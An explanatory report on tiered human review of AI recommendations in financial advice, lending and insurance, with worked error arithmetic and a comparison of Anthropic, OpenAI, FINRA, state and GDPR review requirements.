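# Tiered human review of high-risk AI in financial advice, insurance and underwriting: how it is designed and whether it catches errors

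## What tiered human review is and how its success can be measured

Tiered human review is a way of controlling AI systems in which a person checks the system's outputs, with more checking where a mistake could do more harm. In finance and insurance, these outputs are mostly recommendations about one person, such as to buy a fund, refuse a loan or deny a claim. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, some AI developers require review in their terms of use, and firms add their own rules. The hope is that a competent person who looks at the file will catch the system's mistakes. But a firm can have perfect records of its reviews without knowing how many mistakes, if any, they caught.

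### Three cases

An adviser at a wealth management firm asks an AI assistant for a proposal for a client, a 61-year-old with most of her savings in cash. The assistant drafts a recommendation to put a third of the money into a particular bond fund. The adviser reads the draft, then sends, changes or discards it. *Feathery launches AI proposal generation tool for wealth management firms* (Randall, 2026) reports the launch of one such assistant, Robin, which drafts client proposals from data in Salesforce, Morningstar and other services. If the fund is unsuitable, the client bears the loss, and the firm shares it only if she complains and wins. The US brokerage regulator FINRA holds firms responsible for compliance when they use generative AI, according to the law firm Debevoise in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

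Suppose a lender's AI system scores a loan application below the approval threshold, and a loan officer reviews the file before the refusal goes out. If the score is wrong and the officer upholds it, the applicant goes without the loan or pays more for one elsewhere. The lender forgoes some interest and will probably never discover the error, because nobody can see whether a loan that was never made would have been repaid. If the officer instead approves a loan that the system was right to reject, the lender bears most of the loss when the borrower defaults.

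The last case is a claim for water damage. An insurer's AI system reads the file and recommends denial because it classifies the leak as gradual, and the policy excludes gradual leaks. A claims handler reviews the recommendation. A wrong denial costs the policyholder the repair bill and saves the insurer money, at least until an appeal. A wrong payment costs the insurer. The loan officer and the claims handler therefore each work for a firm that is hurt more by a wrong approval than by a wrong denial, which matters when deciding what counts as success.

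### What a scheme has to settle

All three tools are high-risk features, meaning AI functions whose output can materially affect a person's money, credit, insurance cover or legal position. The refusal and the denial are also adverse decisions, meaning they go against the person concerned. A smaller loan or a higher premium counts as adverse too.

A risk tier is a class that a firm or regulator assigns to a feature or decision to determine which checks it must pass. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe tiers as limits that trigger specific risk management actions. Data with the same label can belong in different tiers depending on how it is used. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, defines five classes, from cosmetic to legally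 critical. The same date can belong in the middle class when it feeds a search index and in the top class when it sets a filing deadline.

The checks take two forms. In output review, a person checks one AI output before the firm delivers it or acts on it. Feature approval is a check of the whole system before the firm puts it into use, usually as part of model risk management, the process banks and insurers use to list, rank, validate and monitor their models. Feature approval can show that a credit model errs in 4% of test cases, but not which applicants the model will misjudge. Output review is supposed to find those applicants.

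Every scheme needs a trigger for human review. The trigger may be the kind of decision. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the terms for customers using its Claude models, requires review of personalised recommendations of specific investment products, credit approvals and denials, and claim outcomes, but exempts paying a claim in full. The trigger may also be the size of the audience. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days, such as the bond fund draft, is "correspondence". Above 25, it is a retail communication, which a qualified registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must approve before use, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains. A third possible trigger is the system's confidence level, with people reviewing only low-confidence outputs.

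Reviewers may check every case or a sample, before or after a decision is released. Review before release can prevent a loss that later review could only find, though a lender can still reverse a refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common vocabulary for these arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance.

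A qualified reviewer is someone whom a rule or policy accepts as competent because of their licence, registration, training or experience. Anthropic asks for training or experience in the field, plus a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. Being qualified in this sense doesn't show how many errors a reviewer will catch. The reviewer's authority matters as much as their qualifications, since a claims handler who can only add a comment to the file can't reduce wrong denials.

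The remaining choice is which records to keep, and measurement depends on it. Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) advises brokerages to monitor both the prompts and the outputs of AI tools, and adds that they must consider FINRA's retention rules for AI-generated material. A log with a name, a date and the word "approved" proves that a review took place. To learn whether the review helped, a firm also needs the AI's original output, the reviewer's change to it and, eventually, the right answer.

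### Ways for a reviewer to be wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output and to discount evidence against it. It was familiar in aviation long before current AI systems, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the Act names. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting mistakes into two types.

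An error of commission is following automated advice that is wrong. For example, the adviser sends the bond fund recommendation although the client's file shows that she needs the cash next spring. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the client already holds much the same bonds through her pension, but the draft doesn't mention this and the adviser doesn't check. Errors of omission are arguably harder for a reviewer to avoid, because the draft contains nothing to disagree with.

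The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject what the system recommended. Some are wrongful overrides, which replace a correct output with a wrong one, so overrides are not proof of vigilance, though people tend to treat them that way. Researchers who study how people use AI advice have other terms for these failings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Comparing rates of over-reliance and under-reliance across studies requires care. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, computes both only over cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so its figures are not detection rates as defined here.

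### Counting the errors that remain

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *d* of the wrong outputs and spoil a share *f* of the right ones, so the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the number of errors only if *e·d*, the errors repaired, exceeds (1 − *e*)*f*, the errors introduced. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) does the same accounting with correct answers, adding repairs to the original number and subtracting the correct answers that review spoils. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, calculates undetected errors as volume × error rate × (1 − *d*). This is correct for undetected errors, but it leaves out the errors that review introduces, so on its own it would imply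 that review never adds errors.

In an illustrative example, the AI produces 10,000 outputs, with *e* = 4%, *d* = 60% and *f* = 2%. The AI gets 400 outputs wrong. Reviewers correct 240 of them and miss 160. They also override 2% of the 9,600 correct outputs, which introduces 192 new errors. This leaves 352 errors, only 48 fewer than before review, even though the reviewers caught 60% of the AI's errors and left 98% of its correct outputs alone.

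If each file takes six minutes, the review takes 1,000 reviewer hours, or about 21 hours for each error removed. In the table, *d* and *f* are fixed and the AI's accuracy varies.

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Missed | Introduced | Wrong after review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 | −420 |
| 4% | 400 | 160 | 192 | 352 | −48 |
| 3% | 300 | 120 | 194 | 314 | +14 |
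| 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 276 | +76 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 | +138 |

The break-even point is *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), here about 3.2%. Below that AI error rate, the same reviewers add more errors than they remove. At an error rate of 1%, even reviewers who caught every mistake would introduce 198 errors while removing 100, so better detection alone is not enough. *f* must fall as the AI improves, and at that error rate it must be below about 0.6% if *d* stays at 60%.

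In practice, *d* and *f* will change. Naito argues that reviewers check less when errors are rare, and so miss a larger share of them. Pay can make this worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting any effort out of them grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Wrongful overrides may also become rarer as reviewers get used to agreeing with the AI. A reviewer who agrees with everything has *d* = 0 and *f* = 0, so the 1,000 hours of review would leave the error rate unchanged.

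Higher volume has the same effect. If AI drafting doubles the number of files and the firm hires no more reviewers, they must either leave half the files unread or spend only three minutes on each.

### Which errors, and at what price

The formula gives every error the same weight, but errors are not equally serious in the three cases. If the insurer sends only denials to review, and 1% of the 10,000 denials are wrong, the table shows that review raises the number of errors from 100 to 238. But 60 policyholders also get paid money they were owed, and the 198 new errors are payments the insurer did not owe. A regulator who cares mainly about policyholders could reasonably call that a success. When errors are weighted by the losses they cause, review is worthwhile, before counting its cost, if *e·d* times the loss from a missed error exceeds (1 − *e*)*f* times the loss from a wrongful override.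 Someone has to choose those weights, and the insurer and the policyholder will choose different ones.

Reviewer time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes that review is worthwhile only when it lowers the probability of error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss an error causes. In the 4% example, the drop is 0.48 percentage points. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a six-minute review costs $6 and breaks even when an average error costs $1,250. A loss of that size is plausible for a mortgage refusal but not for a small travel claim, which is the basic reason for having tiers.

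A good trigger improves the results more than a modest improvement in reviewers would. Suppose the firm can pick out 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs that contain 300 of the 400 errors. Reviewers with the same *d* and *f* miss 120 of the 300 and introduce errors into 34 correct outputs, while the other 100 errors go unreviewed. That leaves 254 errors after 200 hours of work, compared with 352 after 1,000 hours when reviewers read everything. This depends on the trigger finding the errors. If the 2,000 files were picked at random, the same 200 hours would reduce the number of errors by only about ten overall.

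### Finding out the real numbers

The override rate is the easiest figure for firms to produce, but it is a poor measure of how well review works. In the 4% example, reviewers override 432 outputs, a rate of 4.3%. That same rate would leave about 797 errors if reviewers chose the 432 at random, but only 32 if they found all 400 mistakes and spoiled 32 good outputs.

Estimating *e*, *d* and *f* requires knowing which outputs were wrong, but Laux and Ruschemeier warn that for many decisions under human oversight the true outcome is difficult or impossible to identify. The claim is the easiest of the three cases to check, since a second expert can read the policy and inspect the pipe. The fund is harder because whether it made or lost money doesn't show whether it was suitable, so the recommendation has to be judged by what the adviser knew on the day. The refused loan has no repayment record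 to show whether the refusal was wrong.

One way round this is for the firm to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and see whether reviewers catch them. Seeded errors measure *d*, but to measure *f* the firm also needs to mix outputs it knows to be correct into the same queue. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calls for both a false-accept rate on machine errors and a false-correction rate on correct outputs, as well as review time and how often reviewers agree with one another.

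Small audit samples can also mislead. In the 4% example, reviewers leave 9,568 outputs unchanged, and 160 of those are wrong. An auditor who rechecks 100 of them at random will find no errors nearly one time in five. By the paper's formula, finding no errors in 100 files shows only that the error rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 files without an error, and more if the files are similar enough for one flaw in the system to affect many of them.

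## The view that a qualified person should approve each high-risk output

The simplest way to use a reviewer is to have a competent person approve every high-risk output before it reaches the client, borrower or policyholder. AI developers, FINRA and several state legislatures have each adopted some version of this requirement, but they assign the approval to quite different people. None of them makes firms measure how many errors their reviewers catch, so the case for requiring approval has to rest on other grounds.

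### Why approve before release?

The most obvious reason to approve each output before it takes effect is that some mistakes can't be fully corrected later. If an insurer finds that it wrongly denied a water damage claim a month ago, it can still pay the claim with interest. But if it wrongly refused a scan, it can't undo the delay in the patient's care. A lender can reverse a wrong refusal, but by then the borrower may have lost the house to another buyer. In the last two cases, a later check leads at best to compensation, and only for people who find out about the mistake.

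This argument supports requiring prior approval for only some decisions, because waiting also does harm. A mortgage applicant whose file sits in a review queue for two weeks may lose the house.

Another argument for approval is that it makes someone answerable for mistakes. Anthropic says the purpose of its high-risk requirements is for a qualified person to "remain accountable for what is delivered or decided". A regulator can suspend an adviser's licence, which it cannot do to a language model, and an adviser who knows this has a reason to read the draft properly. Even when the review misses an error, the injured client has someone to complain about. But the firm is usually liable anyway, so naming a reviewer on the file helps to prevent errors only if it makes the reviewer work more carefully.

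The strongest argument for this view is that a reviewer may know facts the model lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example from the 1950s, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Similarly, an adviser may have heard on the phone that a client wants to buy a flat next spring. She doesn't have to be better than the model at choosing funds for this knowledge to be useful, so her advantage can remain even if the model improves a great deal.

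The case for approval by a qualified person depends on that person having spoken to the client. A back-office reviewer who works from the same documents as the model has no additional facts about the client that would justify overriding it. Most of the rules below do little to ensure that the reviewer has information the system lacks.

### What the AI developers require

The most detailed terms are Anthropic's. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. It binds everyone who uses Claude, including businesses that reach the model through a cloud provider. These uses trigger review in finance, credit and insurance:

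- a personalised recommendation to buy, sell, hold or allocate among specific investment products, and advice on a person's own taxes
- approving or denying a loan, setting its amount, rate or limit, reducing or closing an existing credit line, and producing a credit score for any of these decisions
- underwriting or pricing a policy, deciding a claim, making a coverage or medical-necessity determination, and cancelling or declining to renew a policy

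For all these high-risk uses, Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or the firm uses it to implement a decision. The firm must also tell that individual that it used AI.

The reviewer must have the authority to change the output. If only a manager can reverse the recommendation and the manager never opens the file, nobody has reviewed the recommendation in Anthropic's sense.

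Anthropic requires the reviewer to have training or experience but sets no minimum for either. The reviewer needs a licence only where the law requires one for the underlying activity. Some US states license claims adjusters and others don't, so a person reviewing the same claim for a leaking pipe may need a licence in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

The review requirement excludes internal drafting, research, summarisation and analysis, as long as they are not the recommendation that finally goes out. Suppose Claude summarises a plumber's report for a claims handler and leaves out the sentence about the pipe bursting overnight. The handler concludes that the leak was gradual and denies the claim. The review requirement arguably never applied, because a person made the decision and the model recommended nothing, yet the model's omission led to the denial. FINRA's *GenAI*, the regulator's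 2026 guidance on generative AI, lists summarising and extracting information as the top use among its member firms.

Anthropic's review requirement also excludes cases where the model applies a fixed rule or formula and exercises no judgement about the individual. A lender that has Claude compare an applicant's debt with her income and apply a fixed cut-off would probably be exempt. This makes some sense, because checking the arithmetic doesn't require an expert. But the mistakes in such a process come from misread payslips, which a reviewer might have caught.

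Finally, where the law permits, a firm can act without review on a recommendation that is wholly favourable to the individual. This covers paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial payment or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify. Loan approvals are not on the list, so the loan officer has to review approvals as well as refusals.

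Anthropic's earlier terms were vaguer and, in one respect, stricter. The June 2024 version covered "integrations" related to financial decisions or insurance, and required the reviewer to be a qualified professional in the field. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs, leaving out dealings between businesses. A compliance officer could have argued either way about whether the requirements still applied to a tool that recommends denials to a claims handler. The handler is an employee, so the output was hardly consumer-facing, but the clause still covered subjective decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*.

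Under the 2026 wording, coverage depends on how the firm uses the recommendation, regardless of who reads it first. It therefore covers more internal tools than the 2025 wording clearly did. The 2026 wording also replaces "qualified professional" with "qualified person". Whether that change weakens review depends on how much credentials help reviewers, which is an empirical question.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including credit, other financial activities and insurance, without human review.

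Compared with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the advice clause is now aimed more clearly at people who build tools for others, and less at someone asking ChatGPT about their own pension. The other clause used to cover high-stakes "decisions" and now covers "actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person. The broader wording matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because an agent may move a client's savings into a fund without producing anything that looks like a decision letter.

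OpenAI's terms are much less specific than Anthropic's. "Appropriate involvement" could mean a licensed adviser who approves every answer, or one who helped to design the tool and checks a sample each month, which would be closer to feature approval. The terms don't explicitly require the person who reviews a high-stakes action to be qualified or to have the power to change it. They also don't exempt decisions in the customer's favour, so on a literal reading an insurer would need a person to review the automated payment of a large claim under OpenAI's terms but not under Anthropic's.

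Both companies can cut off customers who break the terms, but they can observe only part of what those customers do. A developer may see a claim file go into its model and a recommended denial come out, but any human review happens afterwards on the insurer's own systems.

### Brokerage communications

FINRA's approval requirement is much older than generative AI and is based on a different principle, the size of the audience. Rule 2210 generally requires a registered principal to approve material before use only if it is a retail communication, meaning one that goes to more than 25 investors. FINRA makes exceptions for posts in interactive online forums and for messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. A firm can also skip this approval if another firm has already filed the same material and received a favourable letter from FINRA's staff.

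The rules are less strict for correspondence, which goes to smaller audiences. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal to do the reviews and document them in writing, but the firm can decide, based on risk, which messages need review before they are sent. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence beforehand must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and monitor whether they comply, according to *FINRA Rule 3110.06*, a summary by the compliance software company Smarsh. The principal can delegate some of the reviewing to unregistered people but remains responsible for their work, according to Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 3110.08*.

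FINRA's rules and Anthropic's policy can lead to opposite review requirements. Under FINRA's rules, a draft telling one 61-year-old to put a third of her money into a bond fund is correspondence, so it can go out without a principal's prior approval, but a newsletter recommending the same fund to 30 clients can't. Under Anthropic's terms, the personal draft needs a qualified reviewer, while the newsletter probably doesn't because it isn't personalised. FINRA's tiers depend on how many people a bad message can mislead, and Anthropic's depend on how much one person is likely to rely on it. Both are reasonable measures of risk, and a brokerage that uses Claude has to satisfy both sets of rules. However, the adviser who requested the draft can serve as Anthropic's qualified person, so Anthropic's rule doesn't necessarily add a second reviewer.

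FINRA requires firms to keep the final text of each retail communication, its dates of use, the approving principal's name and the date of approval. Firms don't have to keep the draft from before the principal changed it, so the required records can't show what the approvals caught.

FINRA's reviews of firms' communications provide some outside evidence of what qualified reviewers miss. A principal must approve each communication before the firm files it with FINRA. In its July 2026 notice, FINRA reports three years of results from these reviews. Its staff found that 24% of the 4,501 communications filed before first use did not comply with the standards, nor did 10% of the 172,898 filed after first use. Principals had therefore approved about 17,000 noncompliant communications that firms had already used.

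These percentages are error rates after review. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the bad drafts that principals stopped. Some of the problems were presumably minor. New firms, in their first year of filing, produced 889 of the roughly 1,080 non-compliant communications behind the 24% figure, and 69% of what they filed failed. The figures don't separate AI-written material from the rest. Still, a 10% failure rate after approval suggests that a qualified person's signature doesn't make a document safe.

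FINRA itself now wants to end universal prior approval. In its July notice, it proposes that firms write their own risk-based procedures for choosing which retail communications a principal must approve before use. Factors would include the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, whether it recommends an investment and whether it seems tailored to an individual. Firms would therefore begin to consider the stakes for the individual as well as the size of the audience. FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated communications as one reason for the change, and adds that commenters find the current requirement at odds with the extensive use of AI to review or approve communications. It expects no material loss of investor protection, since the content standards would stay the same. The comment period ended on 11 September 2026.

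The same notice includes a smaller proposal, with rough figures that bear on the argument about timing. Firms must currently file fund communications containing the fund company's own performance rankings before using them, and FINRA's staff took an average of 17 business days to review pre-use filings in 2025. FINRA proposes to let firms publish these communications immediately and file them within ten business days. It concedes that investors could act on misleading information before anyone corrects it. Staff reviews of material already in use take about 15 business days, and about 13% of the filings in this category failed to comply. FINRA considers the risk low enough to accept, but someone who thinks investors rarely recover from a bad purchase could use the same figures to argue for keeping the pre-use filing requirement.

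The US Securities and Exchange Commission did approve one amendment to Rule 2210 on 15 October 2026, adding a new exception to FINRA's ban on projected returns, as Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, expects brokers to start sharing targeted returns soon. The exception doesn't change who approves a message, but it makes the reviewer's job harder. A principal can check a stated fee against the prospectus, but no document shows whether an AI-drafted return target for the next five years is right.

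FINRA's guidance on generative AI doesn't require a person to approve every output. It appeared in the annual oversight report of December 2025, which Debevoise notes was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents. FINRA suggests human review of model outputs as one part of ongoing monitoring, along with logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. For agents, it lists acting without human validation and approval among the risks, and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, but it doesn't specify where.

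Requiring a person to approve each output is hard for some AI agents. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes trade execution agents that analyse the market, generate a strategy and carry out the trades, under varying amounts of human oversight. If a principal had to approve each order, the price would often move before the approval arrived. A person can approve the strategy in advance or limit the size of trades, but they are then reviewing the system's instructions instead of each output.

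### Denials of medical care

Health insurance has the strictest version of the approval requirement, and it applies only to decisions against the patient. When a doctor asks an insurer to authorise a treatment, the insurer may refuse because it judges the treatment medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care for that reason. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether the treatment is medically necessary.

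California had long reserved such denials to licensed clinicians, so on this point SB 1120 mainly clarifies that software isn't one. It also requires the reviewer to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Any software the insurer uses must also take account of the individual's clinical information and may not rely solely on group data. These requirements come closer than the AI developers' terms to addressing the argument about missing facts, because the treating doctor has examined the patient and the reviewer must consider that doctor's recommendation. They still don't require the reviewer to phone the doctor or see the patient.

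Other states have followed with laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026, and small differences in wording produce quite different gates:

- Maryland, from October 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care.
- Texas, from September 2025, bars reviewers working for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", though they can use one for administrative support and fraud detection.
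- Nebraska, from January 2026, bars insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity.
- Arizona, from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial personally, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

A doctor who reads the AI's recommendation, glances at the file and agrees would probably satisfy the Nebraska rule. The same doctor is less likely to satisfy the Texas rule, because the system has arguably made part of the determination. Arizona's wording addresses the doctor's state of mind, which is the right focus if the worry is automation bias. But an examiner who has only a signature will struggle to tell whether the doctor exercised independent judgement or simply agreed with the AI. Investigators can look for other signs, such as how long each file was open.

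These laws apply only to decisions about medical necessity, so they don't help the policyholder with the burst pipe. They also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law keeps those plans outside state insurance regulation. Most Americans who get insurance through a job are in such plans.

### When European law counts a person as involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 applies to individual decisions, whereas the EU AI Act mostly regulates systems.

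A firm can still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. If it relies on contract or consent, it must provide human intervention on request and let the person express a view and contest the outcome. A lender can therefore involve a person before refusing an application, or automate the refusal under one of the exceptions and provide human review afterwards to applicants who ask. The second option is much cheaper because most applicants don't ask.

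A firm could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve the system's outputs. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018, which say that human involvement must be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's output, with no real influence on the result, doesn't count. The guidelines don't require the person to hold a licence. Anthropic's requirements that a reviewer "meaningfully review" the output and have the authority to change it are similar, whether or not the company took them from the guidelines.

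In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had examined the cases. The court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

The best-known ruling in this area concerns SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"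 on it. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

A high rate of agreement with the system can't show whether the loan officer in the earlier example reviews cases carefully, for the same reason that an override rate can't measure how well review works. She might uphold nearly every refusal the system recommends because she defers to the score, which would in effect make the score the real decision, or because the score is very accurate and she checks each refusal with care. A lender that wants to look safe could even encourage its officers to overrule the system occasionally, which would improve the statistics but add wrongful overrides.

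The UK inherited Article 22 but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act allows most such decisions with safeguards, including human intervention for people who want it, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

### The approvals that nobody checks

Anthropic's exemption and the state laws on medical necessity both allow favourable decisions without review. The wording of Article 22 is not limited to adverse decisions, but hardly anyone contests an approval, so review on request also leaves most favourable decisions unreviewed.

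There is a good argument for this view. Suppose an insurer's system handles 10,000 claims and recommends paying 9,000 and denying 1,000, and that 2% of the payments and 10% of the denials are wrong. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example, reviewers catch 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly override 2% of correct ones.

| | Wrong before review | Corrected | Introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
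| Denials (1,000) | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| Payments (9,000) | 180 | 108 | 176 | 248 |

Reviewing the denials gets 60 people money they were owed, but it also leads the insurer to make 18 payments it didn't owe. Reviewing the payments stops 108 wrong ones, but it denies money to 176 people with valid claims and delays payment to thousands of others. At these rates, an insurer that cares about its customers should not review the payments.

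The insurer in this example doesn't learn about the errors its reviewers never see. It can truthfully report that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, but they catch only 60 of the 280 errors the system makes, or about 21%. Total errors can also grow over time if engineers adjust the system using reviewers' corrections, because all of those corrections point towards paying more. If they loosened the system until wrong denials fell from 100 to 50 and wrong payments rose from 180 to 300, every figure from the review queue would improve, but total errors would rise from 280 to 350. Other policyholders would eventually pay for the difference in their premiums.

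A claim approved without a reviewer still gets some checking, because insurers have fraud teams and a strong interest in not overpaying. But fraud teams look for dishonest claimants, so they have no particular reason to notice that the system misreads one type of policy.

Unequal treatment is also harder to detect when a reviewer sees only denials. If the system gives the benefit of the doubt to claimants in one postcode but not in another, each denial may seem defensible. The reviewer can see the unfairness only by comparing the denials with the doubtful claims that the system paid.

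It can also be unclear whether a decision is favourable. Suppose a policyholder claims for a new floor and the system pays the full amount, but her policy also covers the hotel she stayed in during the repairs. She got everything she asked for but less than the insurer owed her, and a good handler might have noticed. The problem is worse in lending, because approving a loan that the borrower can't repay hurts the borrower as well as the lender. That is a good reason for Anthropic to have kept credit approvals out of its exemption.

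An insurer can recover most of the lost knowledge at low cost by reviewing a random sample of payments after making them. At the rate assumed here, a sample of 900 would contain about 18 wrong payments. The review doesn't delay anyone's payment, and a reviewer's mistakes do no damage as long as the insurer uses the results to fix the system and not to claw back individual payments. None of the rules in this section that exempt favourable decisions requires such a sample.

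### The gates compared

The rules differ most in what they let the reviewer do. Under California's rule a clinician makes the decision, and under FINRA's a principal can stop a mailing. OpenAI requires human review but doesn't specify what powers the reviewer has. The rules also differ on timing, and the lightest checks may happen after the message is sent.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Reviewer's credential | Reviewer's power |
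|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Personalised investment recommendation; credit decision; underwriting, pricing or claim outcome, with some favourable outcomes exempt | Before delivery or implementation | Training or experience, plus a licence where the law requires one | Can change the output |
| OpenAI, licensed advice | Tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence | Not specified | Licensed professional | Not specified |
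| OpenAI, high-stakes actions | Automated action that materially affects a person, including in credit and insurance | Not specified | None specified | Not specified |
| FINRA Rule 2210, retail communications | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days, with exceptions | Before use or filing | Registered principal | Can approve or withhold approval |
| FINRA Rule 3110, correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Before or after sending, according to risk | Registered principal, who may delegate | Depends on the firm's procedures |
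| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or modification of care on medical necessity | Before the decision | Licensed physician or competent licensed health professional | Makes the decision |
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, or on request afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions | Competence, with no licence required | Can change the decision |

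## The view that checks should fall mainly on the system, in proportion to risk

Bank and insurance supervisors mostly focus on the model rather than its individual outputs. They expect a firm to test each model before using it, monitor its performance afterwards, and spend the most effort on the models that could do the most damage. A loan officer may still read individual files, but supervisors treat that review as one control among several.

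### Errors that no single file reveals

One reason to check the system is the volume of decisions, although the US, UK and Canadian guidance on models doesn't state this explicitly. If a credit card issuer gets a million applications a year and a reviewer spends six minutes on each, the issuer needs 100,000 hours of review, or about 60 full-time staff. That is expensive, but a large bank could afford it, and a mortgage lender with 20,000 applications would need only one or two people. Volume rules out output review only for frequent, low-value decisions, such as small changes to card limits, where a review would cost more than it saves.

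A better reason is that some errors show up only across many cases. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and 3% do. An officer who handles 50 of these loans expects one default and gets one or two, so she has no reason to suspect the model. Across 10,000 loans, the bank expects 200 defaults and gets 300. If defaults are independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 14, so the model is almost certainly wrong.

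Several models can also fail together. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US regulators ask banks to assess this aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on one another or share data and assumptions. A lender might feed the same faulty income estimate into its models for approvals, interest rates and credit limits. An officer who opened the file would see three consistent results and might well be reassured.

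Finally, a check on the system can remove the cause of an error. Suppose a credit model misreads seasonal income and wrongly refuses 3,000 people a year. Reviewers with a 60% detection rate would catch 1,800 of these refusals and miss 1,200, and would have to repeat the work every year. A tester who found the flaw could get the bank to fix it for everyone, but if the tester missed it, all 3,000 refusals would stand. Relying on system checks alone therefore makes the outcome depend heavily on a few people's work, so supervisors care who those people are.

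### From inventory to revalidation

For fifteen years, the main US text on model risk management was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. One of them was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

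The new guidance is looser in several ways. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

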